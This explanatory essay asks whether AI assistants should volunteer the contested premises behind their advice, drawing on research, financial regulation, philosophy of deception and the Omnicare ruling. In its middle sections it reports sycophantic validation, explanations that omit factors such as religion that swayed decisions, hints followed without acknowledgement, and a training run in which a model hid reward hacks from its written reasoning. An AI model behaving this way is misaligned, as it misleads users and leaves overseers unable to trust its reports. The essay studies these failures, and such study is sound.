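# Should AI assistants name the contested premises behind their recommendations?

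## Recommendations and the premises they rest on

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them for facts and for advice, such as which job to take, whether to have an operation or where to put their savings. This advice rests on claims about the world and judgments about what matters, and the person asking may disagree with some of these without seeing them. Doctors and financial advisers had to decide how many of these premises to state long before chatbots existed.

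Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults for *The Mills Review*, which Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, published in July 2026. Among those who had carried out any financial task, 16% used AI for financial services, mainly to get information or suggestions. By comparison, only 9% of people in the UK receive financial advice in a given year. About 28% of AI users strongly trusted tools like ChatGPT to be accurate.

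Take an everyday money question. A homeowner has £300 a month to spare and asks an assistant whether to pay off the mortgage early or put the money into a share index fund, which holds shares in all the companies on a stock market index. The assistant says "invest". That is good advice only if several other things are true:

- Shares will earn more, after tax and charges, than the mortgage costs in interest, over the years the money stays in the fund.
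- The homeowner's income will last, so that a lost job does not force a sale while prices are low.
- The chance of a higher return is worth giving up a certain one. (The UK advice firm behind Octopus Money's *Investing vs mortgage overpayments* describes overpaying as "buying certainty".)
- Being free of debt sooner is worth little beyond the interest it saves.

MoneyHelper, a government-backed guidance service in the UK, tells people considering overpaying their mortgage to clear more expensive debts first, look at their pension, and keep at least three months' money in reserve. *Your clients have already asked AI*, a column in the trade publication Mortgage Soup, adds things that a client does not know to type in, such as a plan to move in two years or a baby on the way.

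### Kinds of premise

A *premise* is a claim that a recommendation depends on for its justification, whether or not anyone states it. For example, advice to invest rather than pay off a loan depends on shares earning more than the loan charges in interest, even if the language model giving the advice never considered share returns.

An *empirical premise* is about how the world is or will be, like the claims about share returns and the homeowner's income. A *value premise* is about what matters and how much, like the claims about certainty and freedom from debt. Market data cannot settle a value premise. Two homeowners with the same loan, salary and forecast for shares can reasonably choose differently if only one of them worries about debt.

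Financial regulation already makes a similar distinction. *One Size Fits None* (2026) explains that suitability standards require an adviser to assess both a client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it, meaning their resources, time horizon and need for ready cash. The language models in that study based their investment advice almost entirely on willingness. A homeowner who types "I'm comfortable with risk" has supplied a value premise but has not indicated whether their salary will last.

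A *decisive premise* is one whose denial would change the recommendation, with everything else held fixed. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to financial figures. It calls an unstated detail "material" if changing it moves the answer by more than the reporting tolerance. Its opening example is an Indian mutual fund that returned 14.72% a year to investors who bought it directly and 13.97% to those who bought through a distributor, so a question about "the fund's return" has at least two correct answers. The test for advice is coarser, since a forecast for shares can drop by half a point without changing a recommendation to invest.

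Whether a premise is decisive also depends on the other premises. The claim that the income will last may decide the matter for someone with no savings but make no difference to someone with two years' expenses in the bank. Changing two premises together can also reverse a recommendation even when changing either one alone would not. A homeowner might still do best to invest after lowering the forecast a little or giving certainty a little more weight, but not after doing both.

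Premises also differ in where they come from. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) separate the facts a user states from the beliefs a model adds. They divide the added beliefs into inferences, which have some support in the request, and assumptions, which have none. In their example, a car buyer mentions harsh winters, which supports asking about snow but does not establish that the buyer must have all-wheel drive. The difference between stated facts and added beliefs matters for the homeowner because people know what they typed but not what an assistant added.

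Many premises mix fact and value in a single word. MoneyHelper begins its case for overpaying with "If you can afford to make extra payments". "Afford" is partly a matter of arithmetic about income and spending, and partly a judgment about which spending is necessary and how small a cushion is tolerable. The same mix appears in TechRadar's *I asked AI for financial advice on everyday money decisions*, in which the journalist Becca Caddy told ChatGPT that she could financially afford a £2,000 holiday but felt guilty about the idea. ChatGPT suggested that the real question was less "Can I afford this?" than whether she was allowed to spend the money on herself.

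The same is true of "safe." Overpaying a mortgage is safe from a market crash, but with many loans the money is then hard to get back, which makes it a poor choice for someone about to lose a job. "Worth it" relies on an unstated weighting. Hallak and colleagues give the example of a request for a "large and cheap" car, which doesn't specify how much extra money a bit more room is worth, so two advisers can meet every stated requirement and still name different cars. To state a mixed premise properly, an assistant has to separate the fact that "you would have two months' expenses left" from the judgment that "two months is enough," which is for the homeowner to make.

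### Three senses of "contested"

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six language models 220 "contested" questions to see how much a model's own position influences its advice. The questions range from whether governments should cancel student debt to whether it is acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands. None has an agreed answer, but the people who disagree differ from question to question, and that affects how an assistant should handle the disagreement.

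Experts disagree on some questions about which other people have no opinion. For example, engineers argue about whether a small software team should build on REST or GraphQL, two ways for programs to request data from a server. Most of the public has never heard of either, and a shopkeeper who wants an ordering app has no view on the choice for the assistant to override.

The disagreement over whether to stand up as soon as a plane lands is the opposite case. Passengers disagree and there is no body of experts to consult, but a user with forty minutes to make a connection is unlikely to object to the premise that standing up at once is fine.

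There are also premises that only this user would reject. Economists don't dispute whether the homeowner's job will last, but the homeowner has heard that the department is closing. Value premises can be contested in this way too. Most borrowers treat interest as simply a cost, but a homeowner whose religion forbids paying it may want to be rid of the loan at almost any price.

These senses often apply together, as they may with student debt, where economists disagree, voters disagree, and the user may well have taken a side. But one sense applies without the others often enough that they need separate names. A *contested premise* is one that informed people dispute or that this user is likely to reject, and anyone arguing about such premises has to make clear which kind they mean. Public dispute alone is a weaker reason to name a premise, because the public sometimes divides over matters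 on which the evidence is one-sided, and presenting those as open would be false balance. It still helps an assistant guess what a given user may think.

An assistant can learn of an expert dispute from the literature, but to predict what this homeowner will reject, it needs to know something about the homeowner, and it may know very little. The risk of a mismatch extends beyond politics and religion. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam and Celik (2025) looked for values such as environmentalism, charity and diversity in how models carry out ordinary tasks. They found that models often differ from people, and from one another, in the values they exhibit.

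### What surfacing is, and what it is not

*Surfacing* a premise means telling the user, without being asked, that the recommendation depends on it. The assistant might say, "This assumes that your job is secure. If it isn't, I recommend building up savings first." The second sentence makes the advice a *conditional recommendation*, which has the form "if you accept X, do A; if not, do B".

Assistants sometimes answer this way. In *I Asked ChatGPT If I Should Pay Off My Mortgage in 2026*, a writer for the personal finance site GOBankingRates asked ChatGPT nearly the same question as the homeowner's. ChatGPT gave an expected return on shares, favoured investing for people with low mortgage rates who could tolerate market swings, and favoured paying off the loan for people who "value certainty over risk" or lose sleep over debt. That question wasn't about a particular person, though. When Caddy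 gave an age and a sum of £20,000, ChatGPT suggested how much to keep in cash and how much to invest before she had said whether she owned a home, had dependants or was comfortable with risk. These are single conversations that journalists chose to report, so they show that both kinds of answer occur but not how often.

Several familiar practices, such as citing sources, can be mistaken for surfacing premises. A citation supports a claim that appears in the answer, but the contested premise may not appear there. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took detailed research questions, removed or blurred details such as the period, place or technical terms, and gave both versions to AI agents that search the literature and write long reports. The vaguer questions led to reports that met the original need less well, and more of them answered a question the user had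 not meant to ask. Yet for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. In the homeowner's case, a link to a century of stock market data supports the forecast for shares, but no link could show that certainty matters little to this person.

Expressing uncertainty is also not enough. Saying "Shares will probably beat your mortgage" attaches a probability to an empirical premise but leaves the value premises unstated. An assistant could be entirely sure about returns and still recommend giving up a certainty that the homeowner valued. Pradhan and colleagues point out that research on conveying uncertainty addresses the state of the evidence but leaves out the adviser's own standpoint, which the user would often want to know.

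General disclaimers are the most common substitute for naming premises. Octopus Money tells its readers, "What's right for you will depend on your own circumstances." This would be equally true of the opposite recommendation, so it doesn't identify a premise behind either one. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA wants AI providers to be clearer about the limits of chatbot guidance. Such a notice could help people judge what kind of tool they are using, but the homeowner would still not learn that the recommendation to invest depends on keeping their job.

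A conflict of interest concerns the adviser's motives. GOBankingRates tells readers that its reviews and ratings "are not influenced by advertisers", but even a reader who believes this doesn't learn whether shares will return more than the interest on the loan. An adviser on commission might state every premise without mentioning the commission. Financial advice therefore needs to disclose both conflicts and premises. *Assumption disclosure* means telling a client what a recommendation or forecast assumes, as distinct from what the adviser stands to gain. Conflicts may well become a problem for chatbots. mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers* quotes a warning in the Mills Review about AI services "with embedded commercial interests".

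Asking a clarifying question is the hardest practice to distinguish from surfacing. Su and Cardie (2026) argue in *Knowing but Not Showing* that a model that answers an ambiguous question with a single best guess has to make hidden assumptions about what the user meant, and that it should ask or say that it needs more information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification, where the problem is clear but some of the information needed to solve it is missing. The homeowner's question is underspecified, because its meaning is clear but it includes no details about the job.

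Asking the user for information would help here, but it is different from surfacing a premise, which means telling the user what the advice depends on. An assistant can do either without the other. "How secure is your job?" does not tell the homeowner how the answer would change the advice. There are also some premises the user cannot supply. *InvestorNerd* (Castillo, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that collects a user's age, employment, income, debts and savings on a form and passes the answers to an AI model for comment. Even if the user completed the form, advice about a mortgage would still need a forecast for shares.

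Asking the user questions also has drawbacks. Yadav and colleagues prompted a small model to check what each figure in its data measured before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but questions back to the user rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. The researchers recommend that an assistant first use what is known about the investor. Failing that, it should state the basis of its answer and name the alternatives that would change it. It should ask only when it has no basis for an answer.

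An experiment by Wen and colleagues provides weak evidence against stating assumptions. In three of its four conditions, agents that stated an assumption and carried on lost more quality than agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. But the researchers suggest that the unnoticed gaps may have been mild. The scoring also compared each report with the original question, and there was no user to correct the assumptions, though allowing such correction is the main reason to state them.

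### The question

When an assistant's recommendation depends on a premise that informed people dispute or that the user is likely to reject, should the assistant state that premise without being asked?

One answer is that assistants should always name the contested premises. A homeowner asking about a mortgage cannot object to a premise that nobody has mentioned, and a sentence or two takes little time to read. But even a one-word answer about a mortgage rests on several contested premises, and a homeowner who has to read all of them may miss the one that matters.

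Another policy is *never unless asked*. The homeowner wanted a recommendation and can always reply "why?". People take advice from doctors and mechanics this way every day, and *deference*, accepting a recommendation because of who gives it without judging the reasons, is often sensible. But people have to suspect a gap before they can ask about it, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* observes that users can rarely know what a model lacks.

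The remaining answer is *only when the premise is decisive and this user is likely to reject it*. This keeps the reply short and gives the warning when it could change what the homeowner does. It is also the hardest answer for the assistant to apply, because the assistant must judge which premises would change the advice if rejected and what a homeowner it barely knows believes. The assistant would also omit any premise that experts dispute but that the homeowner, unaware of the dispute, would accept.

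## What AI assistants assume, and whether they can report it

An assistant that recommends investing instead of paying off a mortgage has given certainty some weight, even if its answer never mentions certainty. Researchers have found such value premises in many kinds of everyday advice. It is harder to establish whether a model can accurately report its own premises, and naming them is less useful to the user if it can't.

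### Values in ordinary advice

In 2025 Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied the values in Claude's answers to real users. For *Values in the Wild*, they took 700,000 conversations from one week in February and kept the 308,210 where the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. They used Claude to label the values in each conversation, counting as a value any normative consideration that seemed to influence a reply. For example, if a user complains that their role at work is a poor fit, Claude might suggest reshaping the role, which would count as valuing "personal agency", or using the job to build new skills, which would count as valuing "professional growth".

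The labels included 3,307 different values, and only 1.4% of conversations had none. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These mostly describe how Claude writes. An adviser can be as professional when recommending the index fund as when recommending the mortgage, so professionalism isn't a premise of either recommendation. Some rarer values are closer to premises. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and someone who puts family duty first might reject advice based on it.

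Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6%, and resisted them in 5.4%. The researchers separately counted the values Claude stated outright. It stated them more often when it resisted or reframed what the user wanted, and left them implicit in routine supportive exchanges. Claude was therefore least likely to state its values when users had little reason to suspect a disagreement. The study covers only one company's assistant, and Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own conversations.

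A count of Claude's values can't show whether people would have chosen differently. The audit by Arunasalam and Celik makes that comparison. Six models completed 30 everyday tasks 100 times each, and 100 crowdworkers in the United States did the same tasks. At least some of the models differed significantly from the people on all 30 tasks, and all six did on 21 of them. The models differed from one another on 27. Some of the tasks involved small amounts of money and an obvious judgment about what it should buy:

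| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a battery for $12.50 from a shop that sells customers' data, or for $15 from one that doesn't | 70% paid more | All six always paid more |
| Buy a fruit basket for $50 at a farmers' market, or for $45 at a chain store | 76% chose the market | Claude always chose the market; the other five did so at most 5% of the time |
| Add a tip to a restaurant bill | 19.1% on average | From 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini 1.5) |
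| Suggest the next language for a Spanish speaker to learn | 56% suggested English | No model ever suggested English |

The battery recommendation rests on the value premise that privacy is worth $2.50. Three in ten people rejected that premise, but any of the six models would have given all of them the same recommendation. Matching the average would not solve this. Arunasalam and Celik point out that if 60% of people would buy the greener of two products, an assistant shouldn't simply recommend it 60% of the time. If it did so at random, it would give 48% of users a recommendation for the product they didn't want.

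None of the models gave an obvious warning that values were involved, and they rarely asked about the user's preferences. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers required answers in a format that a program could read, which left little room for a warning. All six models also chose quite differently when the researchers changed the order of the options in multiple-choice tasks, although no order brought them close to the people's answers. An apparent preference for privacy or the environment may therefore partly be a tendency to choose whatever is listed first. The main data date from August and September 2024, and newer models may choose differently.

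*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models consistently favor some values. The researchers used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums, one about careers, one about friendship, one for advice from men, and one for advice from women. Each dilemma had two options, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. They used GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option, such as "fulfillment" for moving to a city and "stability" for staying in a small town. They then sorted the resulting 2,288 values into four groups: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection.

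The researchers then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick one option in each dilemma without explaining why. For every pair of groups, they calculated how often each model chose each group in the dilemmas that set the two against each other. A group's "winning rate" is the average of its results against the other three, so 0.5 means it won as often as it lost. Benevolence and connection had the lowest rate in all three models. Growth won significantly more often than security, but its lead over achievement was not significant. Security did better in the women's advice forum than in the careers forum.

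This leaning could matter to someone choosing between a better job in another city and staying near a sick parent. But the choice alone doesn't show whether a model's values or its predictions led to it. A model might choose the city because it gives more weight to growth than to connection, or because it predicts that the move will go well and the family will cope. The researchers didn't compare the models' choices with people's, so the results don't show that models give connection less weight than people do. Forcing a choice also removes the discussion of both sides that a real user might get.

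These three studies establish that models make value judgments that some users would reject, often without stating them, but none shows whether users noticed or minded the values in the advice they received. Huang and colleagues had the conversations but didn't ask the users what they thought. The crowdworkers in the audit did the tasks themselves and didn't judge the models' answers, and Chen and colleagues leave the effects on users to future work. A customer who would have paid the extra $2.50 anyway loses little if the assistant doesn't mention privacy. Persuasion experiments address a separate question, whether AI advice changes people's opinions.

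### What models assume about the user

Some premises are about the person asking. Suppose the homeowner writes, "I've started putting the spare £300 into shares. Was that a mistake?" The homeowner may want a frank assessment or reassurance, and an assistant that assumes they want reassurance may approve of a plan it would otherwise have questioned.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompted models to state such assumptions. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The researchers use "assumption" as shorthand and don't claim that models have beliefs. In the first of two prompts, they asked the model for the three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each. One message came from someone who felt left out because a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding. A Llama model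 gave a probability of 0.5 to "hurt and seeking validation", 0.3 to wanting an explanation and 0.2 to wanting empathy. In the second prompt, they asked the model to score nine fixed points from 0 to 1, including whether the user wants emotional support, wants objectivity, or is right.

In messages about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' stated assumptions, appearing in 12–16% of responses. The models' ratings of users also predicted how the models behaved. The more strongly a model rated a user as wanting emotional support, the more its answer validated them (a correlation of 0.62). The more strongly it rated the user as right, the more readily it accepted a doubtful premise in their question (0.47).

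A correlation could arise because emotional messages lead to both high scores and soothing answers. To test for a causal link, Cheng and colleagues trained probes, simple formulas that predict an assumption's score from a model's internal activity. They then strengthened or weakened the matching pattern of activity while the model wrote its answer. Strengthening patterns such as "wants emotional support" made the answers more validating, while strengthening "wants information" made them less so. Strengthening "wants objectivity" unexpectedly made answers more indirect. The researchers caution that the patterns may reflect features of the language that accompany an assumption rather than the assumption itself.

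People seem to want something different from what the models assume. Cheng and colleagues showed crowdworkers posts in which someone asked whether they had behaved badly. When the crowdworkers judged what the writer wanted from other people, 68% of their answers were reassurance or emotional support. When they imagined putting the same question to an AI system, the figure was 54%. Because that is still more than half, an assistant that assumed everyone wanted a frank assessment would often be wrong too, which is a reason to state the assumption and let the user correct it.

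An assistant that did this would need to report the assumption reliably, but *Social Priors* (2026), a later study, found a weaker link between stated assumptions and behaviour. It used the same two prompts on 300 requests for advice. The stated assumptions had a correlation with validating answers of 0.31 in the original model, between 0.15 and 0.35 in three altered versions, and none in a fourth. A model's stated view of the user is therefore a loose guide to how it will answer.

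Asking an assistant for its assumptions can also change its answer. Cheng and colleagues found that models could become more sycophantic after scoring the user on the nine points. If an assistant first writes that the homeowner wants reassurance, it may then provide it. The researchers suggest showing users the assumptions on a dashboard where they can change them, but say it is still unknown how people would react.

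### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

A *faithful explanation* gives a reason that actually produced the answer. An explanation can be sensible without being faithful. "This assumes that your job is secure" is a sensible caveat to investment advice, but the model might have recommended investing whatever it was told about the job.

In the standard test for faithfulness, the researcher changes one factor in the question, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. If the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the factor, the explanation has left out something that influenced the answer.

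Early tests often had a model answer a question twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, its explanation should have mentioned the hint. The explanation was usually the model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a biasing feature of the prompt could influence models' answers, and that their reasoning could justify those answers without acknowledging the feature. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes this work and a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues as showing that models frequently follow hints they don't mention. The 2025 study tested newer models trained to reason at length, and according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), these models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

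People asking for advice seldom include a planted hint, so tests that vary ordinary facts are more relevant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. For each kind of decision, a language model read 30 applications and suggested factors that might affect it. The researchers' program then produced two versions of many applications, one with more of a given factor and one with less. The researchers called a factor "unverbalized" if it flipped decisions more often in one direction than the other, by a statistically significant margin, and the model gave it as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped cases.

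In one example, two loan applications differed only by a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, explaining that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision differed between the two versions of an application.

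The effects were small. Where gender affected a model's hiring decisions without being mentioned, for instance, the model favoured women by about three to five percentage points, so most decisions stayed the same. The models also mentioned many of the factors that influenced them. Ability in Spanish affected QwQ-32B's hiring decisions without appearing among its reasons, but the other six models cited it too often for it to count as unmentioned. The study therefore shows that a list of reasons can be incomplete, but it doesn't show that the listed reasons are usually false.

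Other results suggest that a model's written reasoning can have little to do with its conclusion. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at questions to which the same model gave opposite answers under different conditions. The step-by-step reasoning stayed very similar even though the conclusion had reversed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. If nearly the same reasoning can lead to "invest" or "pay off the mortgage", the homeowner can't learn from it why the model recommended one over the other.

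Written reasoning may be more trustworthy on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model that has to calculate the after-tax return on a fund over 20 years may depend on the steps it writes down. But it can recommend index funds without calculating anything, and much everyday advice can also be given without written reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues add that even necessary reasoning can leave out other influences. In the loan example, the debt calculation might have been essential, but religion could still have changed the decision.

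Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to score well in training without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

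The run concerned cheating on training tasks, which is different from giving financial advice, and it wasn't part of any production model. But a similar problem could affect assistants trained to name their premises. If raters prefer confident advice and mark down awkward admissions, a model could learn to drop the admissions and keep relying on the same premises.

Training might also make explanations more faithful. *CRoS* (2026) presents a method intended to do this. In one of its examples, a hint led seven models to change their answer to a number puzzle from 1, which was correct, to 0. The model trained with the new method gave a more open explanation of the change, which included the phrase "Considering the given answer of 0". These are selected examples, and the model still gave the wrong answer, but a user who read that phrase would know to ignore the hint and try again.

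### Reversing a premise

The same kind of test can check a premise that an assistant has volunteered. Suppose it tells the homeowner to invest if the job is secure, and otherwise to build up savings first. This conditional recommendation is also a prediction about the assistant's own advice, and anyone can test it:

1. Start a new conversation and ask the original question again, adding that the job is secure.
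2. Start another and ask the same question, but say that the job will probably end in the spring.
3. Repeat both several times, since a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and compare how often it recommends investing.

If the advice usually changes from investing to saving, the model correctly predicted that the premise is decisive for its recommendation. If it still recommends investing, the prediction was wrong. The test should use a new conversation because the earlier recommendation could otherwise influence the later one.

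The closest evidence on how well models would report their assumptions comes from Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as judging from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each model then had to say what change to the person's details would have reversed its prediction. The researchers checked whether the model's prediction did reverse for someone with the changed details.

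When the models could name any change, the change usually reversed the prediction (97% of the time on the income task), but it was often much larger than necessary. On another task, OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make it predict that a house cost more than $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it gave the biggest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to give one that was too small, and the success rate on the income task fell to 36%.

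Random variation doesn't explain these failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed changes failed under every wording. Generally stronger models also didn't do clearly better.

The results suggest that an assistant can be more reliable about broad conditions than about exact ones. "If you lost your job and had no savings, I'd recommend saving first" is probably a correct prediction, but it is little help to a homeowner with an insecure job and two months' savings. "I'd recommend paying off the mortgage if your interest rate were above 5.5%" is more useful but also more likely to be wrong. A homeowner paying 5.6% might follow that rule and make extra mortgage payments, even though the same assistant would still have recommended investing if told the actual rate.

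A reversal test can mislead. A sycophantic model might change its advice because the new wording suggests what the user wants to hear. "I care a lot about certainty" reverses a value premise, but it also hints that the homeowner would like to pay off the mortgage. Including a preference for the other option, as in "I'd love to invest, but I couldn't sleep if I lost money," can help separate the two effects. Another check is to change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the homeowner's town. If that changes the advice just as often, the reversal test hasn't shown that the advice depends on the premise.

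The advice can also stay the same for an innocent reason, such as savings large enough to cover a lost job. In that case, the assistant was wrong to suggest that the premise about the job was decisive, but its other reasons may be sound. When the premise is about the world, the model may also ignore the instruction to change it. If the homeowner writes "suppose shares return only 2% a year", the model may keep using its usual forecast, and the test then doesn't show whether the forecast matters to its advice.

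Reversing the stated premises also can't reveal the unstated ones. To find those, a tester has to vary facts the assistant didn't mention, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with religion. For the homeowner, these might include age, sex or whether they have children. A user could test one or two, but testing many factors over thousands of cases is a job for developers and researchers.

The two ways of failing the test affect the user differently. If a stated premise makes no difference to the recommendation, stating it can give false reassurance. The homeowner confirms that the job is secure and feels that the advice has been checked, although the assistant would have given the same advice to someone about to be laid off. If an unstated premise does make a difference, the user has no chance to object to it. For example, an assistant might recommend shares more often to men while giving everyone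 the same explanation about long-term returns.

A stated premise can be useful even if it had no effect on the model's answer. Whether a homeowner with an insecure job should put spare money into shares depends on their finances, and MoneyHelper's advice to keep three months' money in reserve applies however the model arrived at its recommendation. The homeowner can judge the argument on its merits, but even if they agree with every premise, those premises may not be the ones that led the assistant to recommend investing.

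## Honesty and whether an unstated premise misleads

An assistant that tells the homeowner to invest, without mentioning that this gives little weight to certainty, has not stated anything false. The homeowner may still come away with a false belief about the advice. This is the basis of an argument that honesty requires assistants to state some of their premises:

1. People take advice given to them to fit their own aims and the best evidence.
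2. If a recommendation holds only on a premise they would reject, that impression is false.
3. An adviser who can foresee this and stays silent misleads them.
4. Misleading someone needs a justification.

An adviser should therefore state such premises unless there is a good reason not to. Each step in this argument is open to objection, and some objections narrow the conclusion.

### Testing the steps

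Step 1 may be wrong about what people expect. Someone who types two lines to a chatbot may expect generic advice like a newspaper column's, and readers don't assume a columnist knows what job they have. If the homeowner reads the assistant's answer the same way, there is no false impression to correct.

The best reply is that wording affects what people expect. "Many people with low mortgage rates choose to invest" is a remark about borrowers in general, but "You should put the £300 into shares" sounds like advice for one person. The homeowner can also work out that the assistant doesn't know about a job they never mentioned, but it is harder to notice that the answer depends on how much someone minds risk. Still, step 1 is a claim about what users believe, and surveys of whether they trust chatbots to be accurate don't settle it, because advice can be accurate for most people and wrong for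 the person who asked.

Step 2 applies only to premises this user would reject, which answers the usual objection that every recommendation has endless premises. Advice to invest also assumes that the fund is not a fraud and that the homeowner will live long enough to spend the money, but few people would reject either premise.

A more serious difficulty is that the user may be mistaken. Suppose the homeowner believes that shares always lose money over 20 years. The advice to invest depends on a premise they would reject, but it still fits the best evidence and may serve their aims well. The homeowner's impression of the advice is true, so the assistant hasn't misled them by leaving the forecast unstated. Stating it could still help by revealing the disagreement, but this argument doesn't require it. Step 2 works best for value premises, facts the user knows better than the assistant, and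 forecasts that experts dispute.

Step 3 raises the question of intent. Lying is usually understood as saying something you believe to be false, but you can mislead someone with true statements. A seller who says that a car "had one owner", when the owner was a taxi firm, misleads the buyer without lying. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is not in general morally better than lying. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, counts some deliberate omissions as lying. The car seller means to deceive, but it is unclear whether a language model intends anything.

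In everyday deceit, people misrepresent their own beliefs or intentions. In *Scientific deceit*, the philosopher of science Stephen John (2018) argues that scientists deceive by misrepresenting how well the evidence supports a claim, judged by the standards of their field. A creationist geologist who reports well-established findings about the distant past speaks properly, even without believing them. If the same is true of advisers, we can ask whether an assistant's advice misleads without first finding out what the assistant believes.

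However, John's account requires a motive. It defines "wishful speaking" as making a poorly established claim because it would be useful for others to believe it. One example is an epidemiologist who calls a vaccine safe without enough evidence, hoping to keep vaccination rates up. An assistant that leaves out a premise by accident is not doing this. A company that trained its assistant to leave out awkward premises, because confident answers attract more customers, would come much closer.

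Staying silent also differs from making a claim. As John points out, scientists often leave results unpublished without deceiving anyone. Some roles carry a stricter duty, though. The British government's 2007 ethical code for scientists includes the rule "do not knowingly mislead, or allow others to be misled, about scientific matters". Step 3 assumes that advisers have a similar duty to correct false impressions they can foresee. That is plausible when the adviser has just told someone what to do with their money. But the duty doesn't cover objections the adviser had no way to predict, such as a religious objection to interest that the homeowner never mentioned.

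One objection to step 4 is that users want short answers, which may be reason enough to leave a premise unstated. That reason is weaker when the decision involves £300 a month for years and "This assumes your job is secure" adds only six words. It is stronger when little is at stake. Someone choosing between two batteries that differ in price by $2.50 may not find a sentence about privacy worth reading.

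### When an opinion misleads by omission

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) is a detailed legal version of steps 1 to 3. Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing home residents. Before selling shares to the public, it filed a registration statement, which informs investors about a company and its shares. In the statement, Omnicare wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law.

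The federal government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued as well. The funds didn't dispute that Omnicare's opinion was sincere, but they alleged that one of its lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried a heightened legal risk.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a material fact needed to keep its statements from misleading. They do not have to prove in either case that the company intended to deceive them.

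Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the court, held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" has allowed for the possibility that it isn't. But an opinion can also lead people to infer something about how the speaker reached it. An investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" will probably assume the company made a serious legal inquiry. The statement could mislead if the company never consulted a lawyer, ignored its lawyers' advice, or knew that the federal government disagreed.

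The court also limited what a company has to disclose. Suppose six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior colleague had doubts. Leaving out the doubts would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right, because investors know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting facts. Investors also can't sue just because a company didn't state the basis for its opinion. They have to identify a specific omitted fact that conflicts with what a reasonable investor would infer from the opinion and any hedges and warnings around it. A company can avoid misleading investors by stating the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. The justices didn't decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone and sent the case back to the lower courts.

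The ruling closely follows the steps of the honesty argument. A reasonable investor draws an inference from the opinion (step 1), the omitted facts make that inference false (step 2), and the omission misleads whether or not anyone meant it to (step 3). The court didn't have to argue for step 4, because Congress had already made companies liable for misleading omissions in these documents.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but objected to this account of what people infer. He argued that a client relies on a lawyer to decide how much research to do as well as what the law is. By the same reasoning, a homeowner who asks an assistant for advice might be relying on it to decide which considerations matter. This is persuasive for technical questions, such as how many years of market data to examine, but much less so for how much the homeowner minds losing money, because the assistant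 has no expertise in that.

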